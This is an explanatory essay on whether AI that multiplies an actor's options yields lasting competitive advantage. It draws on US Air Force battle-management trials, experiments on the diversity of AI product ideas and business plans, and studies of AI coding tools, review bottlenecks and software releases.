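# Whether AI that multiplies an actor's options creates lasting competitive advantage

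## What does it mean for AI to multiply an actor's options?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can draft plans and designs much faster than people can. Some scholars argue that a firm, a state or a small group with such systems can do more than its rivals in the same time, and that the difference can grow into lasting economic or strategic dominance. Others expect a small advantage, or one that fades once rivals have the same tools. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the phrase "more options" covers several different gains.

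In a hypothetical case, a military planning staff that used to bring its commander three plans for crossing a river now uses an AI system and brings ninety. Each plan is an option, meaning a plan, idea or move that an actor could choose, whether or not anyone carries it out. An action is an option that someone has chosen and carried out. The commander has one force and one river to cross, so thirty times as many options still lead to a single action. Whether the extra plans help the force depends on what else has changed.

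### Wider sets, faster action and better choices

The force may now have moves that it did not have before. One of the ninety plans might send forty small boats across at once and have software redirect them every few seconds, which no human staff could manage. In *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two ways AI can add options. AI can be the new option itself, when an employer or commander picks an AI system for a job that a person or an older tool would have done. AI can also make existing people and tools more capable, so that each is useful in a wider range of circumstances, much as an athlete who scores from several positions is harder to defend against. Most of the ninety plans would probably add no new options. They would rearrange the same boats, roads and battalions,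 and a patient staff could have written them by hand.

AI can also make the force faster. Suppose planning took twelve hours and the crossing another twelve, and AI cuts the planning to one hour. The force can then complete an operation every thirteen hours instead of every twenty-four. Its action rate, the number of actions it completes per unit of time, rises by about 85 percent, although planning is twelve times as fast. Moving the troops is now the bottleneck, the slowest step between having an option and completing it. The increase would be the same whether AI produced three plans in that hour or ninety.

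Military writers often describe fighting as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Elise Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, makes a strong case that AI shortens the time each decision takes, and that advantage moves to those who can act coherently on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks "at computational speed". She adds that a side which filters information, ranks its options and commits early can narrow its opponent's responses. On this view, AI gives one side more options and its opponent fewer. Annett's essay is a forecast with recommendations, and she offers no exercise or battle in which this effect appeared.

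The remaining gain is a better choice from the same set of moves. The board game go isolates this gain because the rules fix the legal moves and the players take turns, so neither can act more often than the other. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that stunned Lee so much that he left the room. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of security commentary. AlphaGo had the same stones, turns and view of the board as Lee, but it recognized more of the position's possibilities.

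The ninety plans help the commander mainly in this last way. If each plan's quality were an independent draw from a bell curve, the best of three would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ninety about 2.5. Having thirty times as many plans would then roughly triple the best plan's lead over an average one, but only if the plans really differ and the staff can recognise the best.

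An actor has an action advantage when it acts more often than a rival or can make moves the rival can't. The term doesn't cover better judgement in choosing among the same moves at the same pace, though that may win just as often.

### Lohn's account of how AI gives an advantage

Giving an actor more options is only one way AI could put that actor ahead. In September 2026, Lohn examined eight types of competitive advantage in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*. His *Dynamite* paper models the value of an added move as a new throw in rock-paper-scissors. Its introduction lists information asymmetries, first moves, more materiel and more moves as examples of what AI can supply.

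An information asymmetry exists when one side knows something that the other does not. Militaries constantly compete for this advantage by hiding their own forces and looking for the enemy's. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, Burdette and six colleagues (2026) concluded that AI will improve the searching side by quickly combining reports from many sensors. They expected the hiding side to respond with AI-assisted deception campaigns. In key findings reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, they also judged that cheaper and more capable uncrewed systems could give large numbers an edge over small fleets of expensive platforms for some purposes, although the expensive platforms would keep important roles.

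The clearest example of a first move comes from computer security. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, discussed it in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both repairing software and attacking it. A state that has this ability first can defend its systems before anyone attacks them, or deter an opponent by planting hidden weaknesses in the opponent's software. Danzig called this advantage "significant but perishable".

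These routes overlap with the three gains in the river case. Better information helps an actor choose among its existing moves, more materiel lets it carry out more actions at once, and additional moves give it more to choose from. The advantage of moving first comes from timing, and one early action may be enough, so an actor could benefit without acting more often or having more plans.

Lohn uses examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance to show that each type of advantage can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but only a limited number, because factors other than AI interfere, bottlenecks remain and adversaries take countermeasures. The lead in AI may also be too small and too brief to be decisive.

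Lohn argues that even a decisive advantage does not guarantee victory. Its holder still needs a "theory of victory", a plan for how the advantage leads to triumph despite an adversary's efforts. In the river case, a commander who crosses brilliantly gains little without a plan for the far bank. Lohn sorts such plans into six categories, including cooperation, dominance and denial. The choice of plan probably affects how useful extra options are. A state that seeks dominance has to impose its will on a weaker rival, while a state that seeks denial only has to stop the rival from reaching its goals, which may take few moves.

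### From more options to a lasting lead

Lohn's warning is that the path from superior AI to worthwhile results can break at several points. The argument that more options bring lasting advantage has the same weakness. Spelled out, it consists of five claims, each resting on the ones before it:

1. AI produces more usable options, meaning options that differ from one another and that the actor could really carry out.
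2. These options become more completed actions.
3. More actions win contests, whether for customers, territory or something else.
4. Rivals cannot soon match the actions.
5. The gain feeds further gains.

For a temporary advantage, only the claims about usable options, completed actions and winning have to be true. If the commander's staff finds a workable plan, the force carries it out in time and the crossing succeeds, the army has won something even if the enemy installs the same software the following month. A temporary advantage matters more when the actor can keep what it won. An army may keep a bridge it has captured, but a shop that wins customers with a lower price can lose them when the shop next door cuts its own.

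A lasting advantage needs all five claims, as removing them one at a time shows. Without usable options the staff has a thick folder and nothing to choose from. If the options never become actions, the folder stays on the shelf, and if the additional actions win nothing, the force is busier and no further ahead. If rivals can match the actions soon, both armies arrive at the river with ninety plans. And if the gain feeds nothing, the lead lasts for as long as copying takes and then ends. (An actor whom nobody could ever match would keep its lead without any growth, but that is a much stronger claim than that rivals cannot match it soon.)

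The number of steps in the argument is itself a reason for caution. Someone who thought each claim 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put a temporary advantage at about 51 percent and a lasting one at about 33 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an argument's conclusion can be probably false even when each step is plausible.

### What rivals can copy

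The claims about rivals and about further gains rest on five ideas from the study of competition, which a street of bakeries can illustrate. One baker buys an oven that halves baking time, six months before anyone else does. The customers who switch to that baker for early bread are a first-mover advantage, a gain that comes from acting before rivals do. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others, happens when the other bakers buy the same oven.

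Suppose one baker's shop stands beside the railway station. Its site is a complementary asset, something the baker needs besides the oven to profit from it. For an actor using AI, complementary assets can be customers, factories, data or authority. If the station baker still earns more after the whole street has new ovens, that baker has a sustained competitive advantage, one that remains after rivals have tried to copy it. The oven may have made the site more valuable, but rivals failed to copy the site. The station baker may then spend the extra profit on a second shop, and the profit from both on two more. This is compounding, in which an advantage helps to produce more of the same advantage.

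The advantage from AI models seems easy for rivals to copy. In McKinsey Quarterly's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage*, the consultancy McKinsey notes that most companies deploy the same language models and writes, "If everyone has the same advantage, it's not really an advantage." McKinsey sells advice on how to stand out, so it has an interest in saying this, but many military writers also worry about copying, and some did so before today's models existed. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine and raised the possibility that private companies would spread its military uses quickly, which would limit first-mover advantages.

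More recent commentary treats rapid copying as a fact. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, rivals once took years or decades to reproduce a discovery, but in AI they take months or even weeks. The article attributes the change to open publications, openly released models and researchers who move between countries. Rivals can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warned that adversaries do not need to break into American defence systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models those systems are built on.

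All of this is much stronger evidence about how fast a rival can copy a model than about how fast it can copy an army or company that has learned to use one. In the Modern War Institute article itself, the competition shifts to computing infrastructure, talent and organisations' capacity to adopt AI quickly and at scale. These complementary assets diffuse more slowly than ideas do.

Complementary assets can also change which actor gains most. The introduction to CSET's *National Power After AI* disputes the view that "the side that leverages modern AI technologies the most and soonest wins". It argues that this view leaves out the new vulnerabilities, costs and accident risks that come with adopting AI, and overlooks how a major innovation changes the value of what states already own. Railways, for example, benefited countries rich in the materials for steel, regardless of who built them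 first. The paper suggests that data-hungry algorithms may favour authoritarian states, which already collect records on their own populations.

Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution is a well-known example of compounding. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), Britain's relative edge generated returns that fuelled further expansion. Higher productivity also spread from Britain to other countries, but for a time Britain's gains compounded faster than they spread, so it pulled away from France and Prussia. Some writers think AI could push this process much further, giving an actor what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

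The actor who moves fastest may not be the one whose gains compound. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes that firms and nations count net benefits, the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Using scenarios, he argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive edge, and that well-prepared actors could overtake early leaders. Suppose a bold firm gains 10 percent a year from AI but loses 4 points of that to accidents, while a careful firm gains 8 percent and loses 1 point. If both started at the same size, the careful firm would be about a fifth larger after twenty years.

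## Does AI produce more usable options, or only more options?

Options are usable if they differ from one another and can be carried out, which a count of options does not show. Most of the evidence comes from military planning trials and from experiments in which people and language models (AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT) worked on the same business problem. Officials in the military trials reported whether plans would work but gave no measure of how much the plans differed. The business researchers measured how much ideas differed but had to rely on other people's ratings of whether the ideas would work.

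### The Air Force's planning trials

The increase from three plans to ninety in the river example matches a figure from a real trial. In July 2025 the US Air Force brought six companies and a team of its own programmers to Las Vegas for DASH-2, the second Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each team had two weeks to write software for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target, a decision the Air Force calls "match effectors." According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, programmers often sat beside the battle managers, who make these choices during a fight, and revised their tools after 45-minute simulations.

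In Air Force experiments, AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, Henley wrote in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

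Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the wider programme, was more cautious. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so catching them takes more expertise than catching absurd ones.

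These accounts do not fully agree. Ten plans is a little over three times as many as three, not thirty times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster, but taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times faster. The officials did not define an option, so they may have counted single pairings of weapon and target in one case and complete plans in the other.

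The definition matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten aircraft, five weapons and six approach routes make 300 combinations, and an experienced battle manager would probably treat most of them as variations on a handful of plans. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but officials gave no separate figure for the quality of the top-ranked ones.

Even when accuracy stays the same, producing more options also produces more bad ones. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a crew with ten options has three bad ones to find, while a tool that produces 300 options leaves 90.

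Some participants came away with a wider view of what they could do. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A single new option like the satellite may be more useful than a hundred more ways to use the aircraft.

In DASH-3, held in the autumn of 2025, AI tools had a harder task, and the claimed results were much stronger. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole courses of action, including the sequence of moves, supporting assets, fuel, timing and risk. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best AI system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made, which took them about 19 minutes. If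 those figures are right, AI improved the quality of the options as well as their number.

Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97 percent result had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its tool could process them.

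So the 48 percent figure probably understates what an experienced staff would achieve on a familiar problem. The trial does show that software can absorb many unfamiliar facts under conditions, common in war, in which tired people forget them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, gave a less dramatic estimate of the tools' value, saying that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point.

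The official articles leave out most of what a reader would need to check the comparison. They do not give the number of operators, the number of plans or the margin of error. They also do not explain who judged whether a plan was viable, by what standard, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. For DASH-3, Henley reported viability only for the best system's plans.

Reporting only the best system makes AI look better than it is, even if nobody intends that. If seven tools each had a true viability rate of 85 percent and each produced thirty plans, their scores would still vary by chance, and the top score would average about 93 percent. Chance variation of this size cannot explain the gap of 49 percentage points between the best system and the human planners, but it could explain much of the difference between a good tool and a nearly perfect one. An air force can reasonably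 buy only the best tool, but it should test that tool again on new problems before relying on the 97 percent figure.

A larger trial in May 2026 combined three kinds of software tool in one workflow to identify possible targets, match weapons to them and then generate courses of action. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the trial validated the potential to "substantially expand the volume of viable options". He also said the data analysis was still under way, and he did not say what share of the options were viable.

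### Are AI's product ideas any good?

The business experiments are less ambitious but much better documented. Researchers began running them soon after ChatGPT appeared, and a pattern had emerged by 2024. In a creative writing task, Doshi and Hauser found that AI help improved individual pieces but made them more alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of whether this holds for new products.

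The human ideas came from 50 MBA students in a 2021 innovation contest, held before AI tools were widely available. They were asked to propose a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of the contest ideas at random and had OpenAI's GPT-4 produce another 200 in May 2023. GPT-4 worked from the same brief as the students, but for half of its ideas it was also given six ideas that had scored well in earlier years. College-age Americans then stated how likely they would be to buy each product, without being told where the idea came from.

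GPT-4's ideas did better than the students'. The average purchase probability was 40.4 percent for the students' ideas, 46.4 percent for GPT-4's ideas from the plain brief and 49.3 percent for its ideas when it was given examples. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Each side supplied 200 ideas, so volume does not explain this result. An organisation could have gained from using AI even if it produced no more ideas than before.

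More persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers had a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, a new panel rated them about the same as the originals. However, raters found GPT-4's ideas somewhat less novel, scoring them about 36 percent on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for the students' ideas.

Stated purchase intent is a reasonable first filter for products like these, but nobody had to build or pay for them. The measure also suits a cheap consumer item better than a military plan. A student can picture a strap that holds a water bottle and decide whether she wants one. It takes expert knowledge to judge whether a plan allows enough fuel for a change of route, and the plan may still fail for a reason no expert foresaw.

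### How much the ideas overlap

A second plan that repeats the first adds little, however good the first is. To measure overlap, Terwiesch and colleagues used software that turns each description into a list of 512 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser get similar lists, while a water-bottle strap gets a very different one. Each pair of ideas then gets a similarity score, which is 1 if their lists point in the same direction. Pairs of student ideas scored 0.22 on average, and pairs of GPT-4 ideas scored 0.41 or 0.43, depending on whether the model had seen examples. After a model rewrote all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 percent of the gap remained, so the AI ideas were alike in substance, not only in style.

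The team then reanalysed data from three earlier experiments, on business ideas for recycling and reuse, unusual uses for objects, and the consequences of imaginary events. The AI ideas were less diverse in every comparison, by margins ranging from small to very large. These datasets used older models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they provide limited evidence about current systems.

Only some newer models narrowed the gap. On a diversity scale where the students scored 0.773, the original GPT-4 scored 0.585 and GPT-4 Turbo, a version from a year later, scored 0.756. But o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored lowest at 0.495 because it repeatedly suggested desk organisers. Diversity evidently depends on how a company trains and configures a model, so newer models are not necessarily more diverse.

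Users can also address this through their choice of models. Drawing equally on models from four companies gave a score of 0.763, statistically no different from the students' score. But GPT-4 Turbo alone had reached almost the same score, so this is not a strong argument for mixing suppliers. *IDEAFix* (2026), which presents a framework for testing whether prompts can push models away from obvious ideas, reports that models from different companies converged on similar solutions, heavily weighted towards digital technology. This further weakens the case for mixing. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel but did not break this pattern of convergence.

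Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied ideas from GPT-4o when their instructions gave it a different starting point each time. Diversity rose from 0.679 to 0.757 when they asked it to answer as a series of random people, such as a nursing student who worked night shifts. Diversity fell when they asked the model to make its existing ideas bolder, which added a scent to many of them. It was lower still, at 0.452, when they asked for one idea in each of many separate sessions, because the model had no access to its earlier suggestions. A firm that gives a hundred employees the same chatbot and the same question may therefore get far fewer than a hundred distinct ideas.

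Random personas did not always make models' output as diverse as people's. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors from diverse people with metaphors from models playing such people, and every human group was more diverse than the simulated ones. Making the models' output more random increased diversity but made the text less fluent. Perhaps personas work better for products because a night-shift nurse has needs that other people don't, which lead to different products, while a persona gives the model less to use when writing a metaphor.

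Generating more ideas helps too, but slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea lay from the nearest AI idea as they enlarged the AI pool. Going from 100 to 1,000 AI ideas reduced the average distance by about 12 percent, from 0.546 to 0.478. The improvement had not levelled off at 1,000, and this may be good enough for a firm that pays almost nothing per idea. The most isolated student idea was still far from its nearest AI idea, at 0.711. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises a related 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

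The overlap may not matter much for consumer products. The less a student idea resembled anything GPT-4 had produced, the less people wanted to buy it, so many of the ideas that only the students reached were weak. The students and the model also produced exactly the same number of ideas that were above the median on both novelty and purchase intent. Overlap matters more when the aim is a portfolio of different bets, or when an opponent can prepare for the obvious plan. It would also matter more if rival firms received the same ideas.

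### AI as the author and judge of business plans

A strategy takes longer to describe than a product idea, and its parts have to be consistent with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) tested whether language models could write complete business plans and whether they could evaluate them. Evaluating plans matters as much as writing them for anyone who has many to read.

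For the writing test, the researchers obtained 309 applications to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gave each accepted company €30,000, office space and advice. After removing incomplete applications and those in the local language, they randomly picked five that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected. Each application described a problem, a solution, a market and a plan for reaching customers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, the founder's description of the problem, and it wrote the other three parts.

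The researchers then recruited 250 people with experience investing in young companies. Each evaluator read ten plans and was randomly shown either the founder's version or the AI version of each, without a label. The researchers had also corrected the founders' spelling and grammar so that writing errors would not sway the evaluators.

Evaluators rated the AI plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the founders' plans. They recommended about 62 percent of the AI plans for the accelerator, compared with 57 percent of the founders' plans. Their stated likelihood of investing was about 49 to 50 out of 100 for the AI plans and about 47 for the founders'. These differences are small, but plans from a cheap tool still scored higher than plans from people who were trying to start a company.

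AI had a lead of 0.29 standard deviations over the founders whom the accelerator had rejected, but no lead over those it had accepted. AI seems to have brought weak plans up to the standard of decent ones without improving on the good ones, which would help a poor strategist more than a strong one. The founders had also already identified the problems, which is the hard part in many businesses. The sample included only ten problems, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of company.

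To test the model's judging, the researchers used 138 plans from a business school's startup competition, all described fully in text, and 541 evaluations by 137 venture capitalists and other investors. The model scored each plan three times on the judges' own criteria, and the researchers averaged the results. The AI scores and the investors' average scores had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Agreement was highest on finances, at 0.57, and lowest on innovation, at 0.21, so the model was a reasonable guide to whether a plan's numbers looked sound but a poor guide to whether investors would find the idea new.

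Individual investors hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.25 on a standard measure of agreement between raters. The AI scores and the investors' average scored 0.51. Part of that difference arises because an average of several judges is steadier than any one of them. Even so, an AI judge that matches experienced investors this closely could be a useful first filter for large numbers of plans. Neither test measured whether the startups succeeded, so AI may only have learned to write and recognise what investors like to read.

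Csaszar and colleagues expected that if AI stayed at roughly its 2024 level, it would speed up the search for strategies without necessarily improving them, since ideas would cluster in areas that the training data covered well. Over time it would become a standard tool, like a spreadsheet. If AI kept improving, firms that adopted it well could win a series of temporary advantages. If it surpassed the best human strategists, they expected profits to go to firms with complementary assets such as patents, brands and supply chains. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so the second scenario, in which AI keeps improving, best describes the present.

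They also took seriously an objection from scholars who see strategy as forming and testing an original theory about where value lies. On this view, a model trained on past text will tend to reproduce conventional strategies, which give a firm nothing that its competitors lack. The evidence on overlap partly supports this worry. But Csaszar and colleagues point out that reframing a question takes almost no effort with AI. A bank, for example, could ask how it would work if it were run like a spa. A new framing can lead to options that searching within the old one would never find. Terwiesch and colleagues saw something similar when random people and random design constraints gave the model new starting points.

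### Why thirty times the options is not thirty times the value

Terwiesch and colleagues describe searching for ideas as drawing repeatedly from a distribution of quality. An inventor can throw bad ideas away, so only the best one counts. The best idea improves with more draws, a higher average quality, or more variation. In the students' contest, AI raised the average. The Air Force's thirtyfold increase was in the number of draws, where returns diminish quickly.

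If the quality of the river plans follows a bell curve, the best of ninety is on average 2.47 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. Multiplying the number of plans by thirty again, to 2,700, raises the best to only about 3.5, because once the staff has found a very good plan, most new ones are worse.

This assumes that the plans are independent, which plans from one model seldom are. All ninety might depend on the far bank being free of mines. If the enemy has mined it, all ninety fail together, and choosing among them doesn't help. Suppose the correlation in quality between any two plans is 0.75. Then only a quarter of the variance in quality comes from what differs between the plans. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the part that differs has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, and the gain from picking the best of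 ninety halves, from 2.47 to 1.23.

The staff also has to recognise the best plan. Suppose the staff's scores for the ninety plans have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The highest score will reflect both the plan's quality and luck in how the staff judged it, and on average only half of the plan's apparent lead will be real. The gain halves again, to 0.62. The expected gain is r × √(1 − ρ) × E(n), where E(n) is the expected best of n independent draws, ρ is the correlation between plans and r is the correlation between the staff's scores and true quality within the set.

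| Average gain over a typical plan, in standard deviations | Best of 3 | Best of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent plans, perfect choice | 0.85 | 2.47 |
| Plans with a correlation of 0.75, perfect choice | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Plans with a correlation of 0.75, scores with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Ninety plans still beat three by the same ratio in every row. But a commander with three independent plans and perfect judgement would gain 0.85, more than the 0.62 from ninety similar plans and fallible judgement. With the same fallible judgement, three independent plans would gain 0.42, so a commander with ninety similar plans would have thirty times as many options but gain only about 50% more.

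The correlation of 0.75 is an assumption. None of the experiments measured how closely the quality of one AI plan tracks that of another, and the overlap scores for product ideas measure similarity of meaning, not quality. The figure of 0.5 for judgement has better support. If each investor's score in the startup competition was a shared opinion plus an independent error, then the agreement of 0.25 that Csaszar and colleagues found between individual investors implies that one investor's score correlates with the shared opinion at 0.5. By the same reasoning, the AI scores correlate with it at about 0.7. A manager might therefore choose better by letting AI shortlist the plans, provided that the investors' shared opinion is a fair guide to quality.

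The calculation may overstate the gain, because similar plans are harder to rank than different ones. The differences between them are smaller, but a judge's errors stay the same size. If the staff's 0.5 came from judging a wide variety of plans, and the staff's errors were just as large for the ninety similar ones, the gain would fall to about 0.34.

In some fields, though, the bell curve may understate the value of extra options. A few startups earn more than all the others put together, and a few inventions change an industry. Suppose that, at every level of value, a plan worth twice as much is only four times as rare. The best of ninety independent plans would then be worth about five times the best of three. Venture investors have more reason than army planners to want many ideas, as long as the ideas are independent enough to include an outlier.

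Extra options help most when most plans fail and someone can quickly identify one that works. If each plan independently has a 1 percent chance of working, three plans give the actor about a 3 percent chance of having at least one good plan, and ninety plans raise that about twentyfold, to 60 percent. If each plan has a 48 percent chance, like the human plans in DASH-3, three already give an 86 percent chance, and the other 87 can add at most 14 percentage points. A programmer looking for a rare fix to a software fault often benefits from more options because a test can reject the failures in seconds. The river commander can't test ninety crossings, and the subtle errors that General Claude described are the kind that people miss in a quick reading.

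## How many of the extra options become completed actions?

An option must pass through several steps before it benefits an actor. Someone generates it, someone checks that it would work, and someone with authority approves it. People or machines then carry it out, and it may or may not affect customers or an enemy. Rejections at any step lower the share of options that become actions, and delays lower the action rate.

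### Why faster planning may hardly matter

In a hypothetical headquarters, writing a plan takes 16 minutes, and approving and executing it takes another hour. If AI cuts the writing to 8 seconds, about the time General Claude gave for the Air Force's tools, planning becomes 120 times as fast. But the whole cycle only drops from 76 minutes to just over 60, making it about 1.26 times as fast. Approving the plan 16 minutes sooner would save about as much time without AI.

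Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Here p is 16/76, or about 21 percent, and s is 120. Even if planning took no time, the cycle would be only 1.27 times as fast, because the other 79 percent of the time would remain.

The formula assumes that each step begins only after the previous one ends. If the staff already writes the next plan while the troops carry out the current one, the force completes one operation an hour with or without AI. Faster planning then helps only when events make a plan obsolete and the staff needs a new one immediately, which probably happens often in war.

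Producing more options can even slow the cycle down. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a plan, checking ninety takes fifteen hours. Office workers report a milder version of this problem. *AI is cutting hours of office work* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, who said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. If the 11 hours do not already account for that time, more than half of the saving disappears. These figures are the workers' own estimates, and Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute that published them.

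### From writing code to releasing software

Options are easiest to follow from start to finish in software, because programmers' tools record almost every step. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a "commit" and gathers commits into a "pull request", which colleagues review before merging it into the main program. The team then publishes new versions of the program, called "releases".

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They compared three generations of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer; and agents that work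 on a task alone. The table shows the increases they measured for the first two, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

For all three generations together, commits rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them at the start of a busy period. But when developers bought a GitHub subscription with no AI features, their commits rose briefly and then fell back to normal, which makes this explanation less likely.

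Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines human effort with the previous stage's output. How much AI helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

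A simplified version shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work reaching a stage and H the human effort there, both starting at 1 and weighted equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling A alone raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by about 26 percent, which is also roughly the most that any increase in A can achieve. If that output then passes through a second stage with the same weights, elasticity and human effort, the final gain is only 10 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the model has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1.

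Released software may still fail to attract users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply so in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The share of apps that failed to find even a modest audience had grown. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not had time to discover them, and the data were not enough to tell which.

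Counting releases may understate the gain, since a release with five new features counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) addresses this problem more directly, using records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it late or never. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of finished pieces of work that firms put into use rose slightly, but the rise could be chance, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The pieces had not become larger either, judging by how long a statistical model predicted they would take. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more code back for revision, so the people checking the code seem to have been the bottleneck.

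### A company that let software do the checking

Unlike those two studies, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) closely follows one software company's attempt to complete all this additional work. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

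The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer completed 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2. Some of this increase would have happened without AI. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods estimated average increases of 14 and 18 percent after adoption. Neither was clearly distinguishable from chance, but these methods probably understate a gain that grows with practice. Developers did not seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

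Human reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which tripled in number while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each with about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

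This removed much of the bottleneck, so far without obvious harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But both measures miss faults that take months to appear. The company may have cut a step that added little, or it may be accumulating undetected errors. Its example shows that an actor can complete actions faster by requiring less checking. Firms that kept their old standard of review would get less from the same tools, which may partly explain why Chen and Stratton found so little additional output.

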